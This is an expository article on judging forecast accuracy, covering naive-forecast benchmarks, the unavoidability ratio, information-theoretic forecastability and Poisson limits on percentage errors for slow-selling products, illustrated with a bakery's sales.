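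Davydenko and Fildes overstate the case against the ordinary average. Suppose the naive forecast misses by 10 loaves on each of two products, and the method misses by 5 on one and 20 on the other. The method's total error is 25 loaves against 20, or 25% more. If every loaf of error costs the same, the ordinary average of the two error ratios, 1.25, is the right answer, and the geometric mean, 1, hides the increase. The geometric mean instead measures the factor by which the method typically changes the error. It is also unusable if the method is perfect on even one series, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value. Someone judging one forecast of one series can ignore the dispute over averages, but the warning about small divisors still applies.

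### A weak rival, but a fixed one

Someone might object that all these ratios go back to ranking forecasts against each other. The baker wanted to know whether an error of 8 loaves is good, but learns only that another forecast did worse, which doesn't help much if that forecast is bad.

Unlike most competing methods, the naive forecast has no settings to tune and depends only on the sales records, so two people with the same records will get the same figure. The MASE divisor is the average size of the change in sales from one period to the next, which is a property of the data, like their range. The ratio of a method's error to the naive error doesn't change when another method is added to the comparison, though the method's rank might.

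Dividing by the error of a simple forecast can also show that a forecast is poor even though its error looks small by itself. The Tehran stock-market model, for example, had an average error slightly larger than the index's usual daily movement.

The naive forecast is a fixed benchmark, but it is harder to beat on some series than on others. In the Tourism competition, the first to use MASE, few methods beat it on yearly series, according to *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*. A ratio of 0.95 would be respectable there. The naive forecast is easier to beat on the bakery's sales, which jumped up and down around 100 in the training period. It missed by 10 loaves on average, while a constant forecast of 100 would have missed by only 5.5, so beating the naive forecast by 20% on such a series is unimpressive.

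I think the objection is therefore half right.

Requiring a ratio below 1 screens out forecasts that aren't worth having, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are good. The baker can easily set a higher standard by trying several simple forecasts, such as the last value, last week's value and the average, and dividing by the error of whichever did best in the training period. The bakery has only one pair of training days a week apart, which is too few to judge last week's value. Of the other two, the constant 100 did better in training. On the holdout days, the method's MAE was 20% lower than the constant's, which is a fairer measure of the method than its 63% improvement over the daily naive forecast.

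The report should name the simple forecast the baker chose for comparison, along with the horizon and the period used to calculate the divisor. Even then, the baker can't tell whether 0.8 is close to the best anyone could do with these sales, because the lowest achievable ratio depends on how much of the day-to-day change is chance.

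## Estimating the smallest attainable error from the naive forecast

The naive forecast can also help the baker estimate the smallest attainable error, because its errors contain the same chance variation that limits the accuracy of every other method.

Morlidge (2013) developed this idea in *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* after drafting a forecasting policy for a large company. The policy defined a good forecast as one with no bias and as little variation as possible. A colleague asked how they would know whether they had one, and Morlidge had no answer. Paul Goodwin of the University of Bath later worked out the mathematics.

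### The unavoidability ratio

Goodwin's calculation splits each day's sales into a signal, which a perfect method would forecast exactly, and noise, which no method can forecast. The noise averages zero, has the same variance σ² every day, and is independent from one day to the next.

A perfect method misses only by tomorrow's noise, so its MSE is σ². The naive forecast repeats today's sales, which include today's noise. Its error is therefore

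naive error = change in signal + tomorrow's noise − today's noise

The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². If the change in the signal is unrelated to today's noise, its average square adds to this total. The average square of any quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, so

perfect MSE / naive MSE = σ² / (2σ² + V + M²)

where V is the variance of the signal's day-to-day changes and M is their mean. Morlidge calls this the unavoidability ratio.

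If the signal is flat, V and M are both zero and the ratio is 0.5, however noisy the sales are. The square root of 0.5 is 0.71, so the best possible RMSE is about 71% of the naive forecast's. Morlidge uses the same figure, rounded to 0.7, for the relative MAE.

In the training period, the bakery's naive forecast missed by an average of 10 loaves. If the signal is flat, the smallest attainable MAE is about 7.1 loaves. In that case, the baker's method, with an MAE of 8, has closed about two thirds of the gap between the naive forecast and the best attainable one.

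The 0.7 ratio for absolute errors holds exactly only for some kinds of noise, including normal noise. For a flat signal, it is 0.67 with Laplace noise and 0.75 with uniform noise. If a bakery sells either 90 or 110 loaves each day with equal probability, a constant forecast of 100 always misses by 10. The naive forecast is right half the time and misses by 20 otherwise, so its MAE is also 10. No method can achieve a lower MAE here, although the constant forecast halves the MSE.

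### Trends, seasons and drifting levels

A predictable change in the signal lowers the ratio, because a perfect method accounts for the change and the naive forecast doesn't. If sales rise by 6 loaves a day and the noise has a standard deviation of 6, the ratio is 36 / (72 + 36), or 0.33.

A weekly pattern can make the smallest attainable error a much smaller fraction of the naive forecast's error. Suppose a bakery sells about 100 loaves on six days of the week and 160 on Saturdays, with a noise standard deviation of 6. The signal changes by 60 twice a week, so its average squared daily change is 7,200/7, or about 1,029. The ratio of the noise variance to the naive forecast's mean squared error is 36 / (72 + 1,029), or about 0.03, and a perfect method's MAE is about a fifth of the naive forecast's.

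In SAS's *Q&A with Steve Morlidge of CatchBull (Part 1)* (2014), Morlidge accepts predictable seasonality as an exception and suggests lowering the target for such products by perhaps 0.2. That reduction is far too small for this bakery. It is better to compare the method with the seasonal naive forecast. Last Saturday's sales contain the same Saturday effect, so the pattern cancels and the ratio returns to 0.5 for squared errors.

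The formula can also set a floor that nobody can reach. Suppose the level of sales moves each day by a random amount with the same variance as the noise. Then V = σ² and the formula gives 0.33. To achieve that, a forecaster would have to know today's true level, which the noise obscures, and tomorrow's random movement. The best method that uses only past sales has a ratio of 0.87. Morlidge distinguishes avoidable error, which depends on a theoretical bound, from what forecasters can achieve with existing tools, but in this example better tools wouldn't help without new information.

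### A test on an autoregression

A first-order autoregression is one of the simplest models in which today's value carries over into tomorrow's. If y is the difference between a day's sales and their long-run average, the model is

tomorrow's y = φ × today's y + new noise

where φ (phi) is a number between −1 and 1. With φ = 0.8, a day with sales 10 loaves above average leads to an expected 8 above average the next day. With φ = −0.5, it leads to an expected 5 below average.

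The best forecast is φ times today's y, and its MSE is the noise variance σ². The naive forecast misses by the new noise minus (1 − φ) times today's y. The variance of y is σ² / (1 − φ²), so

naive MSE = σ² + (1 − φ)² × σ² / (1 − φ²) = 2σ² / (1 + φ)

Dividing σ² by this gives a ratio of (1 + φ)/2. The table compares this ratio with the result of Goodwin's formula if the forecaster treats φ times the previous value as the signal. The ratios for absolute errors assume normal noise.

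| φ | Best possible ratio, squared errors | Best possible ratio, absolute errors | Goodwin's formula, squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 1 (random walk) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The formula is correct only when φ = 0. For any other φ, the series violates one of Goodwin's stated assumptions, that today's noise doesn't affect the change in the signal. In an autoregression, part of today's noise becomes part of tomorrow's signal. When φ is positive, some of the noise that the naive forecast carries forward belongs in the forecast, but the formula counts all of it as error.

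The smallest attainable relative MAE can therefore be below or above 0.7, depending on the series. A method with a ratio of 0.95 is as accurate as possible if φ is 0.8, but poor if φ is −0.5.

The bakery's training sales tended to alternate above and below 100 loaves. The correlation between neighbouring days is −0.48, which suggests a minimum relative MAE of about 0.51, or 5.1 loaves. A constant forecast of 100 had an MAE of only 5.5 loaves in training, less than the supposed minimum of 7.1. If the minimum is 5.1 loaves, the baker's method has closed only about 41% of the gap between the naive forecast's error and the minimum.

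But eight days are too few to estimate φ reliably. The standard error of the correlation is about 0.35, so the true value could easily be zero or slightly positive. If φ were 0.2, the smallest attainable error would be 7.7 loaves, and the method would be nearly as accurate as possible.

### What companies achieved

Morlidge first tested the ratio on two businesses, using absolute errors. The first made fast-moving consumer goods with many promotions, and its managers often changed the statistical forecasts. Its data covered 124 products over 52 weeks. The second sold consumer durables, many of them irregularly, and its data covered 880 products over 28 months. The ratio was below 0.7 for 2% of products in the first business and 9% in the second, and almost never below 0.5. The forecasts were worse than the naive forecast for 27% and 26% of products, respectively.

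In a larger 2014 study, Morlidge collected nine samples from eight businesses that used statistical forecasting software and sold to consumers or other companies. The samples covered about 17,500 products over an average of 29 weeks or months. In all but one sample, the forecasts were made one period ahead.

The median ratio ranged from 0.94 to 1.06 across the nine samples. Overall, 52% of products had forecasts worse than the naive forecast, ranging from 42% in the best sample to 62% in the worst. Only 5% had a ratio below 0.5. Morlidge concluded that a ratio of 0.5 is a good approximation of the lowest that anyone can achieve in practice.

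The data don't support that conclusion well, because they show how low these companies' errors were, not how low they could have been. The results of forecasters who do worse than the naive forecast on half of their products are poor evidence of how accurate forecasts can be. The study would have found the same 5% even if a better method could have halved the errors on many of these products.

Even the 5% is hard to interpret. Morlidge notes that these forecasts may have been good, but that the products may also have been made to order, the samples small or the forecasters lucky. The study required as few as 12 periods per product. With 12 forecasts of a flat series and normal noise, even a perfect method's ratio typically varies by about 0.12 around 0.71, so it will sometimes fall below 0.5 by chance.

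The finding that half of the forecasts were worse than naive is more convincing, since luck would rarely give a good method a ratio above 1 over so many periods. But at least a third of the actuals in the company data were zero, and absolute errors can be misleading for products with many zeros. If a product sells either nothing or a fixed batch each month, independently of other months, a forecast of its true average has an expected relative MAE of exactly 1. Some of the forecasts that seemed useless may therefore have been as good as an unbiased forecast could be.

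The study also compared the ratio with conventional accuracy (100% minus MAPE). A plot of the nine samples showed no visible relation, and the samples with the best and worst accuracy had similar ratios. Morlidge takes this to mean that percentage accuracy does not indicate how well a company forecasts given its data. Both measures use the same errors but different divisors, so we would expect a weak relation, and nine medians are too few to show that there is none.

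In SAS's *Q&A with Steve Morlidge of CatchBull (Part 3)* (2014), Morlidge says that a product's ratio also fluctuates over time, most often because managers' adjustments introduce a changing bias. Morlidge recommends tracking a moving average of the ratio, or an exponentially smoothed average, which gives recent periods more weight.

### One forecast for each series

Morlidge ran the same analysis on the M3-competition, in which experts applied 24 methods under controlled conditions. The data were 334 monthly industry series, forecast one month ahead. The best methods had median ratios close to 0.7, and an automatic version of the Box–Jenkins method, a standard statistical technique, had a median of 0.76. Six methods had medians of 0.98 or more. Each method did worse than the naive forecast on 32% to 50% of the series, which Morlidge found surprising for forecasts made by academic experts.

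This is less surprising because each method made only one forecast per series at this horizon. The naive forecast beats a perfect one whenever tomorrow's noise is closer to today's noise than to zero. For a flat series with normal noise, the probability of this is arctan(2)/π, or about 35%. A perfect method would therefore have lost to the naive forecast on about 35% of such series and had a ratio below 0.5 on another 35%.

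Morlidge also calculated what would happen if the naive forecast replaced every forecast that had done worse than it. The average ratio, weighted by volume, would fall from 0.78 to 0.58, close to the practical limit of 0.5. But nobody knows in advance which forecasts will do worse. The same replacement would lower the ratio even for perfect forecasts of flat series, from 0.71 to 0.56, so most of this gain could be luck.

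Morlidge warns against overinterpreting these results and says that the M3 series are unlike a company's product data. None of the M3 values is zero, and the median accuracy was 93%, about twice that of the company samples. The naive forecast was also about twice as accurate on the M3 series, so the M3 forecasts were more accurate largely because the series were less volatile.

### The best method is unknown

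In *Toward a More Precise Definition of Forecastability*, Boylan (2009) had already defined forecastability as the smallest error achievable on average in the long run. The definition uses a long-run average because a single forecast can hit a value exactly by luck. Boylan explained that this smallest error is hard to determine because it depends on finding the right method, and there are endless possible methods. A series can therefore look very hard to forecast until someone tries a method that works.

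Boylan therefore recommends a range instead, from the lowest achievable error to the error of a simple benchmark. In SAS's *Business Forecasting*, which reprints the article, Boylan warns that the naive forecast is often too weak a benchmark, especially for data with a trend or seasonality.

A process without any noise can also look volatile. A standard example is the rule

next value = 4 × value × (1 − value)

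Starting from 0.3, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09. In the long run, neighbouring values have a correlation of zero, so the naive forecast has the same MSE as it would on a flat signal with independent noise of the same variance. A forecaster who used the unavoidability ratio would conclude that half of this MSE was unavoidable, but someone who knew the rule and the exact current value could predict the next value without error.

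Even a forecaster who knows the rule can't predict accurately for long, because an error in the starting value roughly doubles with each step on average. An error of 0.001 becomes as large as the whole range of values in about ten steps. The smallest attainable error therefore depends on the forecast horizon and on how precisely the forecaster can measure the starting value.

Peter Catt made the same objection in a 2009 article. Tashman (2009), in *Guest Blogger*, reports that Catt compared six sample series ranging from completely forecastable to essentially unforecastable. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, did not reliably distinguish them. Catt preferred approximate entropy, which measures how regularly similar stretches of a series lead to similar next values.

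Boylan's example of the Hénon map, a chaotic process, shows that regularity isn't enough to make a series easy to forecast either. The series counts as stable by approximate entropy, but a forecaster who saw only a short stretch of it would probably not work out the rule that generates it. Conversely, a volatile series can be easy to forecast if it follows another series with a delay and the forecaster has both.

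A forecaster can approximate the floor by trying several methods, combining their forecasts and looking at similar series. With enough holdout data, the lowest error found can be far below the floor only by luck, but the floor may be much lower than that error. In the SAS interview, Morlidge suggests a similar check for random walks. If smoothing with a trend, smoothing without one and last year's value all fail to beat the naive forecast, the series is probably unforecastable for practical purposes. Failing to find a pattern can't prove that the series has none.

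### Forecastability as information

Catt (2026) returned to the question without assuming that any method is the best. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* defines forecastability as the mutual information between the available data and the future value, which measures how much knowing the data reduces the uncertainty about the future value. It is zero only if the two are unrelated.

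The definition applies to forecasts that give probabilities instead of a single number. The penalty for each forecast, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and grows as the probability gets smaller.

Suppose half of the days at a shop are busy and half are quiet, and each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. A forecaster who ignores yesterday always gives a 50% chance of a busy day, for a log loss of 0.693. A perfect forecaster who knows what yesterday was like gives an 80% chance that today will be the same, for an average loss of 0.500. The difference, 0.193, is the forecastability one day ahead, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

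A forecaster who says 90% when the correct probability is 80% has an average loss of 0.545, which is 0.148 less than the loss from always saying 50%. That is 77% of the possible improvement, a share Catt calls the exploitation ratio. It is a version of the share of the gap closed, with both ends of the gap precisely defined.

This estimate is possible because no method that uses the same data can reduce the average log loss by more than the mutual information. A method achieves the full reduction only if it gives the true probabilities. DelSole established this in 2004 in research on climate prediction. Any method's loss is therefore the sum of an unavoidable part, which depends on the data, and an additional part caused by the method's faults. A more complex model can reduce only the additional part.

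Mutual information also captures patterns that correlations miss. In the chaotic rule example, neighbouring values have a correlation of zero, but the mutual information between them is infinite because today's value determines tomorrow's exactly.

For data that follow a normal distribution, there is a simple link to RMSE:

smallest attainable RMSE = standard deviation of the data × exp(−forecastability)

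For a first-order autoregression, the forecastability h periods ahead is −½ ln(1 − φ²ʰ). One period ahead, this gives:

| φ | Forecastability (nats) | Best RMSE / standard deviation | Best RMSE / naive RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

The series with φ = 0.95 is the most forecastable of the five, but no method can reduce the naive forecast's RMSE by more than about 1%, because the naive forecast already uses nearly all of the available information. The series with φ = 0 is unforecastable, yet forecasting its average cuts the naive forecast's RMSE by 29%.

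### How forecastability changes with the horizon

The busy and quiet days in the example have a forecastability of 0.193 one day ahead, 0.066 two days ahead and 0.024 three days ahead. Catt calls the whole sequence a forecastability profile. For the autoregression with φ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.16 nats one period ahead, 0.46 at five periods and 0.22 at ten. (Catt's text says that it stays above 0.5 up to ten periods ahead, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

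Forecastability doesn't always fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. One of Catt's examples is a monthly series in which each value depends on the previous month and on the same month a year earlier. If the forecaster uses only the latest value, forecastability is 0.14 nats one month ahead and almost zero six months ahead, but it rises to 0.49 nats twelve months ahead. The best forecast's RMSE is 13% lower than that of the long-run average at one month, about the same at six months and 39% lower at twelve. A forecaster who stopped checking at the first horizon with almost no predictability would therefore miss the twelve-month horizon, which is the most predictable.

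*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) uses the profile to list the horizons worth modelling, which are those where forecastability exceeds a threshold the forecaster chooses.

The smallest attainable error, relative to the naive forecast's, depends on the data used to forecast as well as on the series. Suppose a bakery's walk-in sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 6 loaves, and its telephone orders vary independently with a standard deviation of 8. Total sales then have a standard deviation of 10, and the naive forecast has an RMSE of 14.1. A baker who sees only past sales can't get the RMSE below 10, which is 0.71 of the naive RMSE, but one who also reads the order book can get it down to 6, or 0.42 of the naive RMSE.

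This qualifies Morlidge's statement in the later SAS interview that the same limits apply to forecasts that use outside variables. No method can forecast noise, but part of what looks like noise in the sales records may be predictable from other data. The 0.7 for a flat series therefore isn't a limit for someone who has the order book.

### What remains hard to estimate

These results all concern the true mutual information, which a forecaster must estimate from data. Catt says the estimates are most practical with no more than three past values as inputs and at least 200 observations. With more inputs, such as prices, weather and promotions, estimating the limit can be as hard as building the forecasting model. If the series' behaviour changes, earlier estimates may no longer apply, and a reliable new one may need a long run of new data.

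The simplest version uses only one past value. Catt tested an estimator of this kind on artificial series with known forecastability. Its average error was 0.027 nats with 240 observations and 0.065 nats with only 30 pairs of past and future values. An error of 0.027 nats would shift the estimate of the smallest attainable error by about 3% under the formula for normal data, and an error of 0.065 nats would shift it by 6% or 7%.

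On real data, estimated forecastability is weakly related to accuracy for a single series. In Catt's test on the monthly M4 series, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.11 for exponential smoothing and 0.13 for a neural network called N-BEATS. The relationship was much clearer between the ten groups of series. For N-BEATS, the median MASE was 37% lower in the most forecastable group than in the least forecastable one. Catt attributes much of the difference between the single-series and group results to noise, because the accuracy of each series at each horizon is measured from a single error.

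A low estimate of mutual information doesn't prove that a series is unforecastable, since older values, combinations of values or outside data may hold information that the latest value doesn't. The exact limit applies only to log loss. If the baker judges a point forecast by MAE, mutual information doesn't give an exact minimum error in loaves unless the baker also knows the shape of the distribution. The groups in the M4 test are relative to the other series in that collection, and Catt describes a scale that would work for any series as an open problem.

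## Why items sold in small numbers have large percentage errors

Estimating the smallest attainable error from past sales can take hundreds of observations. For goods that many people buy one at a time, average sales are enough to estimate it, because they determine how much sales vary by chance. An error of 40% is almost the best possible for a product that sells 4 a day and very poor for one that sells 400.

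### Many customers with a small chance of buying

Blue Yonder's blog post *Forecasting few is different* explains the idea with a shop that expects to sell five pretzels a day. To be sure of selling exactly five, the shop would need five customers who are each certain to buy one, and no other possible customers. The average would also be five with six customers who each have a 5/6 chance of buying one, or with ten who each toss a coin to decide. A real shop has thousands of possible customers, each with a tiny chance of buying a pretzel.

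Suppose each of n customers independently buys one pretzel with probability p. One customer's purchases have a variance of p(1 − p), and the variances of independent customers add up, so

mean = n × p

variance = n × p × (1 − p) = mean × (1 − p)

| Customers | Chance that each buys | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 4.75 |
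| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 4.998 |

As the customers become more numerous and less predictable, the variance approaches the mean. The limit is the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of selling exactly k items is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ (lambda) is the sales rate, the average number sold per period, and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. The variance equals the rate, so the standard deviation is its square root. A product that sells 100 a day has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of its average. One that sells 10,000 a day has a standard deviation of 100, or only 1%, because the decisions of more customers offset each other.

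### The smallest error for each sales rate

A forecaster who knows the rate exactly still misses by this chance variation. If the rate is a whole number, the smallest possible errors are

smallest MAE = 2 × λ × P(λ)

smallest WAPE = 2 × P(λ)

Deviations above and below the average balance out, so the MAE is twice the sum of (k − λ) × P(k) over all k above λ. The Poisson formula implies that k × P(k) = λ × P(k − 1), so each term in the sum equals λ × (P(k − 1) − P(k)). When the terms are added, everything cancels except λ × P(λ), so the MAE is 2 × λ × P(λ).

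Ruzankin (2020), in *On absolute central moments of Poisson distribution*, credits the result to Crow and Ramasubban, who found it independently in 1958. Elezović (2026), in *The mean absolute deviation of the classical discrete distributions*, approximates the mean absolute deviation as √(2λ/π) for large rates λ. Dividing this by λ gives a smallest WAPE of about 80% divided by the square root of the rate.

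| Average sales a day | Smallest MAE | Smallest WAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 35% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 25.2 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 35.7 | 1.8% |

If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution and average fewer than about 64, the expected WAPE of a daily forecast can't be below 10%, even if the forecaster knows the average exactly. Halving the lowest achievable WAPE takes about four times the sales.

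The first row is the bakery's special loaf, for which a forecast of zero has the lowest MAE. The same is true of any product that sells fewer than about 0.69 a day on average. Lokad, a forecasting software company, compared methods in dozens of retail stores and found that always forecasting zero usually had the lowest MAE or MAPE, by a comfortable margin.

A forecast of the correct average has an expected WAPE of 2 × e^(−λ) for such products, which reaches 190% for one that sells once in 20 days. Forouhesh (2026), in *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing*, treats errors above 200% as catastrophic failures. Established methods made such errors on 10% to 21% of items in Walmart sales data, compared with 0.8% for Forouhesh's method. Many of those items sell rarely, so chance could account for some of the failures even if the forecasts had the right averages.

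The percentage error also depends on the length of the period. If daily sales are independent and follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, weekly sales follow one with a mean of 35. The smallest possible WAPE is 35% for the daily forecast and 13% for the weekly one, although the forecaster has the same information. Blue Yonder recommends measuring errors over the period that matters for the decision. A shop should judge strawberry forecasts by the day, because yesterday's leftover strawberries can't meet today's demand. If it orders shirts once a month, it can judge shirt forecasts by the month, because a shirt that sells two weeks late does no harm.

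### The bakery against the Poisson limit

If the bakery's sales are Poisson with a mean of 100 loaves a day, the smallest expected MAE is 7.97 loaves, which is a WAPE of 8.0%. The baker's method has an MAE of 8 loaves and a WAPE of 8%, so it did about as well as a forecaster who knew the sales rate exactly.

The sales records are compatible with the Poisson assumption but can't confirm it. Over all twelve days, the variance of sales is 97.5, close to the average of 100, but over the eight training days it is only 39. Poisson sales would vary that little or less in about 9% of eight-day stretches. The previous section's estimates of 5.1 and 7.1 loaves are lower because they came from those eight days.

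Four holdout days are also too few to show that the method is nearly perfect. Its RMSE of 8.37 is below the Poisson limit of √100 = 10, so either the baker was lucky or the bakery's sales vary less than Poisson sales. The standard error of the MAE is about 3 loaves, so a method with a long-run MAE of 11 could easily have scored 8.

Relative to the Poisson limit, the bakery's forecast is worse for rolls than for loaves, although rolls have the lower WAPE. The rolls in the earlier example sell about 2,000 a day with an MAE of 100, which gives a WAPE of 5%, compared with 8% for loaves. The Poisson limit for 2,000 rolls is 1.8%, so the error on rolls is 2.8 times its limit, while the error on loaves is at its limit.

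### Equally good forecasts with unequal errors

Tichy and colleagues call the mistake of reading such differences as differences in quality the "naïve scaling trap". Their artificial forecasts for Walmart illustrate it, because they were equally good in every department but had very different errors.

To make these forecasts, they started with 853,720 sales records from 28 days in April and May 2016, one for each product, shop and day. They worked out which mix of sales rates across all products best explained the records. Then they picked a rate for each record at random, giving likelier rates a higher chance. A record of three sales might get a rate of 2.2 or 4.1. Among records with a rate near 2, actual sales then varied like Poisson sales with an average of 2.

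Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because they use the sales themselves. The procedure ignored which department a product belonged to, so any difference between departments comes from how fast their products sell:

| Department | Average sales per product, shop and day | WAPE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.368 | 0.901 |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.496 | 0.740 |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.766 | 0.244 |

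A department's average sales aren't enough to calculate its limit. If every food product sold 2.45 a day, the smallest WAPE would be about 50%. The department's 37% is lower because its sales are concentrated in a few fast sellers with small percentage errors. Two products that each sell 50 a day have a combined limit of 11.3%, while two that sell 1 and 99 a day have a combined limit of 8.7%. The forecaster has to calculate the smallest expected error for each forecast and then add up these errors.

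### Why to group by forecast

Tichy and colleagues turned this into a general procedure for judging forecasts of many products. The first step is to group forecasts of similar value, with those of about 1 in one group, about 2 in another and about 4 in a third. Forecasts for one apple variety can fall into several groups if it sells faster in some shops than in others.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why grouping products by actual sales makes even a perfect forecast look biased, though most people would find this grouping more natural. Products that sold nothing must have had forecasts above zero, so every forecast in that group was too high.

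Suppose half of a shop's products sell 1 a day on average and the other half sell 3, and a forecaster uses each product's true average as its forecast. Among the products that sell nothing on a given day, the average forecast is 1.24. Among those that sell 5, it is 2.94. The forecasts seem too high for products that sold little that day and much too low for those that sold a lot. This apparent bias disappears when the products are grouped by forecast, because those with a forecast of 1 sell 1 on average and those with a forecast of 3 sell 3.

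The illusion also rewards bad forecasting. If managers look only at the day's best sellers, a forecaster can please them by exaggerating every high forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) gave the problem its name and showed that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes discredits even the most skilful ones when the data contain a lot of noise. Tichy gives the example of a pundit who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody checks the prediction in good years, but the pundit gets television interviews when a crisis comes.

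### From the ideal error to a grade

The next step is to calculate the error that a perfect Poisson forecast would have for each group. If the actual error is close to this, the forecasts for that group have little room to improve.

The procedure works with MAE or WAPE, but Tichy and colleagues mainly use the ranked probability score, which judges a whole forecast distribution instead of one number. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, argues that point forecasts alone aren't sufficient for low counts. With X and Y as two independent random draws from the forecast distribution, the score for one day is

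average of |X − actual| − ½ × average of |X − Y|

If the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error. Tichy and colleagues divide the average score by average sales, as in WAPE. The score changes smoothly with the sales rate, whereas the best forecast under MAE jumps from zero to one at a rate of 0.69.

To grade the distance from perfection, they imagine sales that vary more than Poisson sales around the forecast. They define each grade by the variance of sales when the forecast is 10, and set separate grades for bias, which they measure as average forecast divided by average sales. For other forecasts they use

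variance = forecast + f × forecast^1.5

where f is a constant for each grade. An exponent of 1 would suit extra noise that is independent for each sale, and an exponent of 2 would suit noise that affects all sales together, such as an uncertain number of visitors to the shop. They chose 1.5 as a compromise and found that it matched the pattern of real errors well. The last column applies the formula to a product like the bakery's loaves:

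| Grade | Variance at a forecast of 10 | Average forecast / average sales | Approximate WAPE at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Excellent | 18 | 1.015 | 15% |
| Good | 26 | 1.03 | 20% |
| OK | 37 | 1.07 | 24% |
| Fair | 48 | 1.2 | 28% |
| Insufficient | 73 | 2 | 36% |
| Unacceptable | 136 | 4 | 49% |

Each group gets a score from 0% (unacceptable) to 100% (perfect), depending on where its error falls between these curves. The overall rating is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by the number of observations. A manager who prefers a familiar measure can instead compare the forecast's WAPE with the WAPE a perfect forecast would have for the same products. Tichy (2024) points out that a WAPE of 55% isn't very worrying if a perfect forecast would have 53%, but requires action if a perfect forecast would have 2%.

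### Ratings of real forecasts

Tichy and colleagues rated five sets of forecasts for the M5 data:

| Forecast | Rating for noise | Rating for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial ideal forecast | 99.9%, perfect | 98.2%, perfect |
| LightGBM, a machine-learning model | 66.4%, good | 87.6%, excellent |
| Average for the same weekday over the last 28 days | 57.4%, OK | 53.1%, OK |
| Naive forecast, updated daily | 41.0%, fair | 36.9%, fair |
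| The same number for every product, shop and day | 16.4%, insufficient | 71.3%, good |

Setting the scale fixed the last noise grade in advance. The naive forecast's bias rating is more informative. The forecast's total was within 0.01% of total sales, but it was too low after days without sales and too high after unusually busy days. These errors cancel in the total, but grouping by forecast reveals them.

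The departments also rank differently by rating than by WAPE. LightGBM had a lower WAPE for food (57%) than for household goods (66%), but the household forecasts got the better rating for noise, 75.6% against 64.9%. This is plausible because the artificial forecasts had a WAPE of 37% for food and 50% for household goods, so LightGBM's error was about 1.5 times the ideal for food and 1.3 times for household goods. The hobby forecasts most needed work because they were 14% too low on average.

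The larger test used Blue Yonder's own forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's. It covered more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day in October 2023, all forecast one day ahead:

| Product group | WAPE | MAE | Rating for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | 37% | 1.72 | 88.7%, excellent |
| Food kept at room temperature | 58% | 1.01 | 80.2%, excellent |
| Non-food | 75% | 0.50 | 79.3%, excellent |

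The WAPE doubles from the first group to the last, but most of the increase comes from slower sales. The charts by group also showed unusually large errors for the fastest-selling room-temperature products, which led to an investigation that the overall WAPE probably would not have prompted.

The word "excellent" calls for caution because Tichy and colleagues chose the grades themselves, and their employer, Blue Yonder, has filed patent applications on the method. The overall rating for Sainsbury's was 84.7%, against 66.4% for LightGBM on the M5 data, but this doesn't prove that Blue Yonder's model is better. LightGBM forecast up to 28 days ahead, and the Sainsbury's test left out forecasts below 0.1 a day. It also left out every case where the forecast was 20 or more and nothing sold. If the forecast was right, the shelf was almost certainly empty and leaving the case out is sensible, but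 the rule would also remove some of the model's worst mistakes.

Slow sellers have larger percentage errors because of the arithmetic of counts, so the finding doesn't depend on the grades. Anyone can check this result by simulation.

### When the Poisson limit is too low

Customers often buy more than one item. If an average of 50 customers a day buy two loaves each, the bakery still sells 100 loaves, but its sales vary by chance as much, in percentage terms, as 50 single purchases would. The smallest WAPE is then 11.3% instead of 8%. The effect can be much larger in wholesale. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* mentions builders who buy large quantities of one paving stone at once. If a store sells 1,000 stones a day in orders of 100, the smallest WAPE is 25% instead of 2.5%. Tichy and colleagues think that bulk purchases explain much of the gap between the Sainsbury's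 forecasts and the Poisson limit.

The limit also assumes that the forecaster knows everything that affects the sales rate. Suppose weather that the baker can't foresee makes the bakery's rate vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. The variance of sales is then 100 + 10² = 200, and the smallest possible WAPE rises to about 11%.

Such influences matter most for large numbers. For a product that sells a million, the Poisson limit is a WAPE of 0.08%, which no real forecaster should expect to reach. Blue Yonder says that if a shop forecasts a million sales and makes 800,000, the cause is a biased forecast, not unavoidable fluctuation. The chance decisions of single customers can't explain such a gap, but an unforeseeable event might. The Poisson limit is therefore a useful benchmark for products that sell a few items a day, but much less useful for the bakery's rolls.

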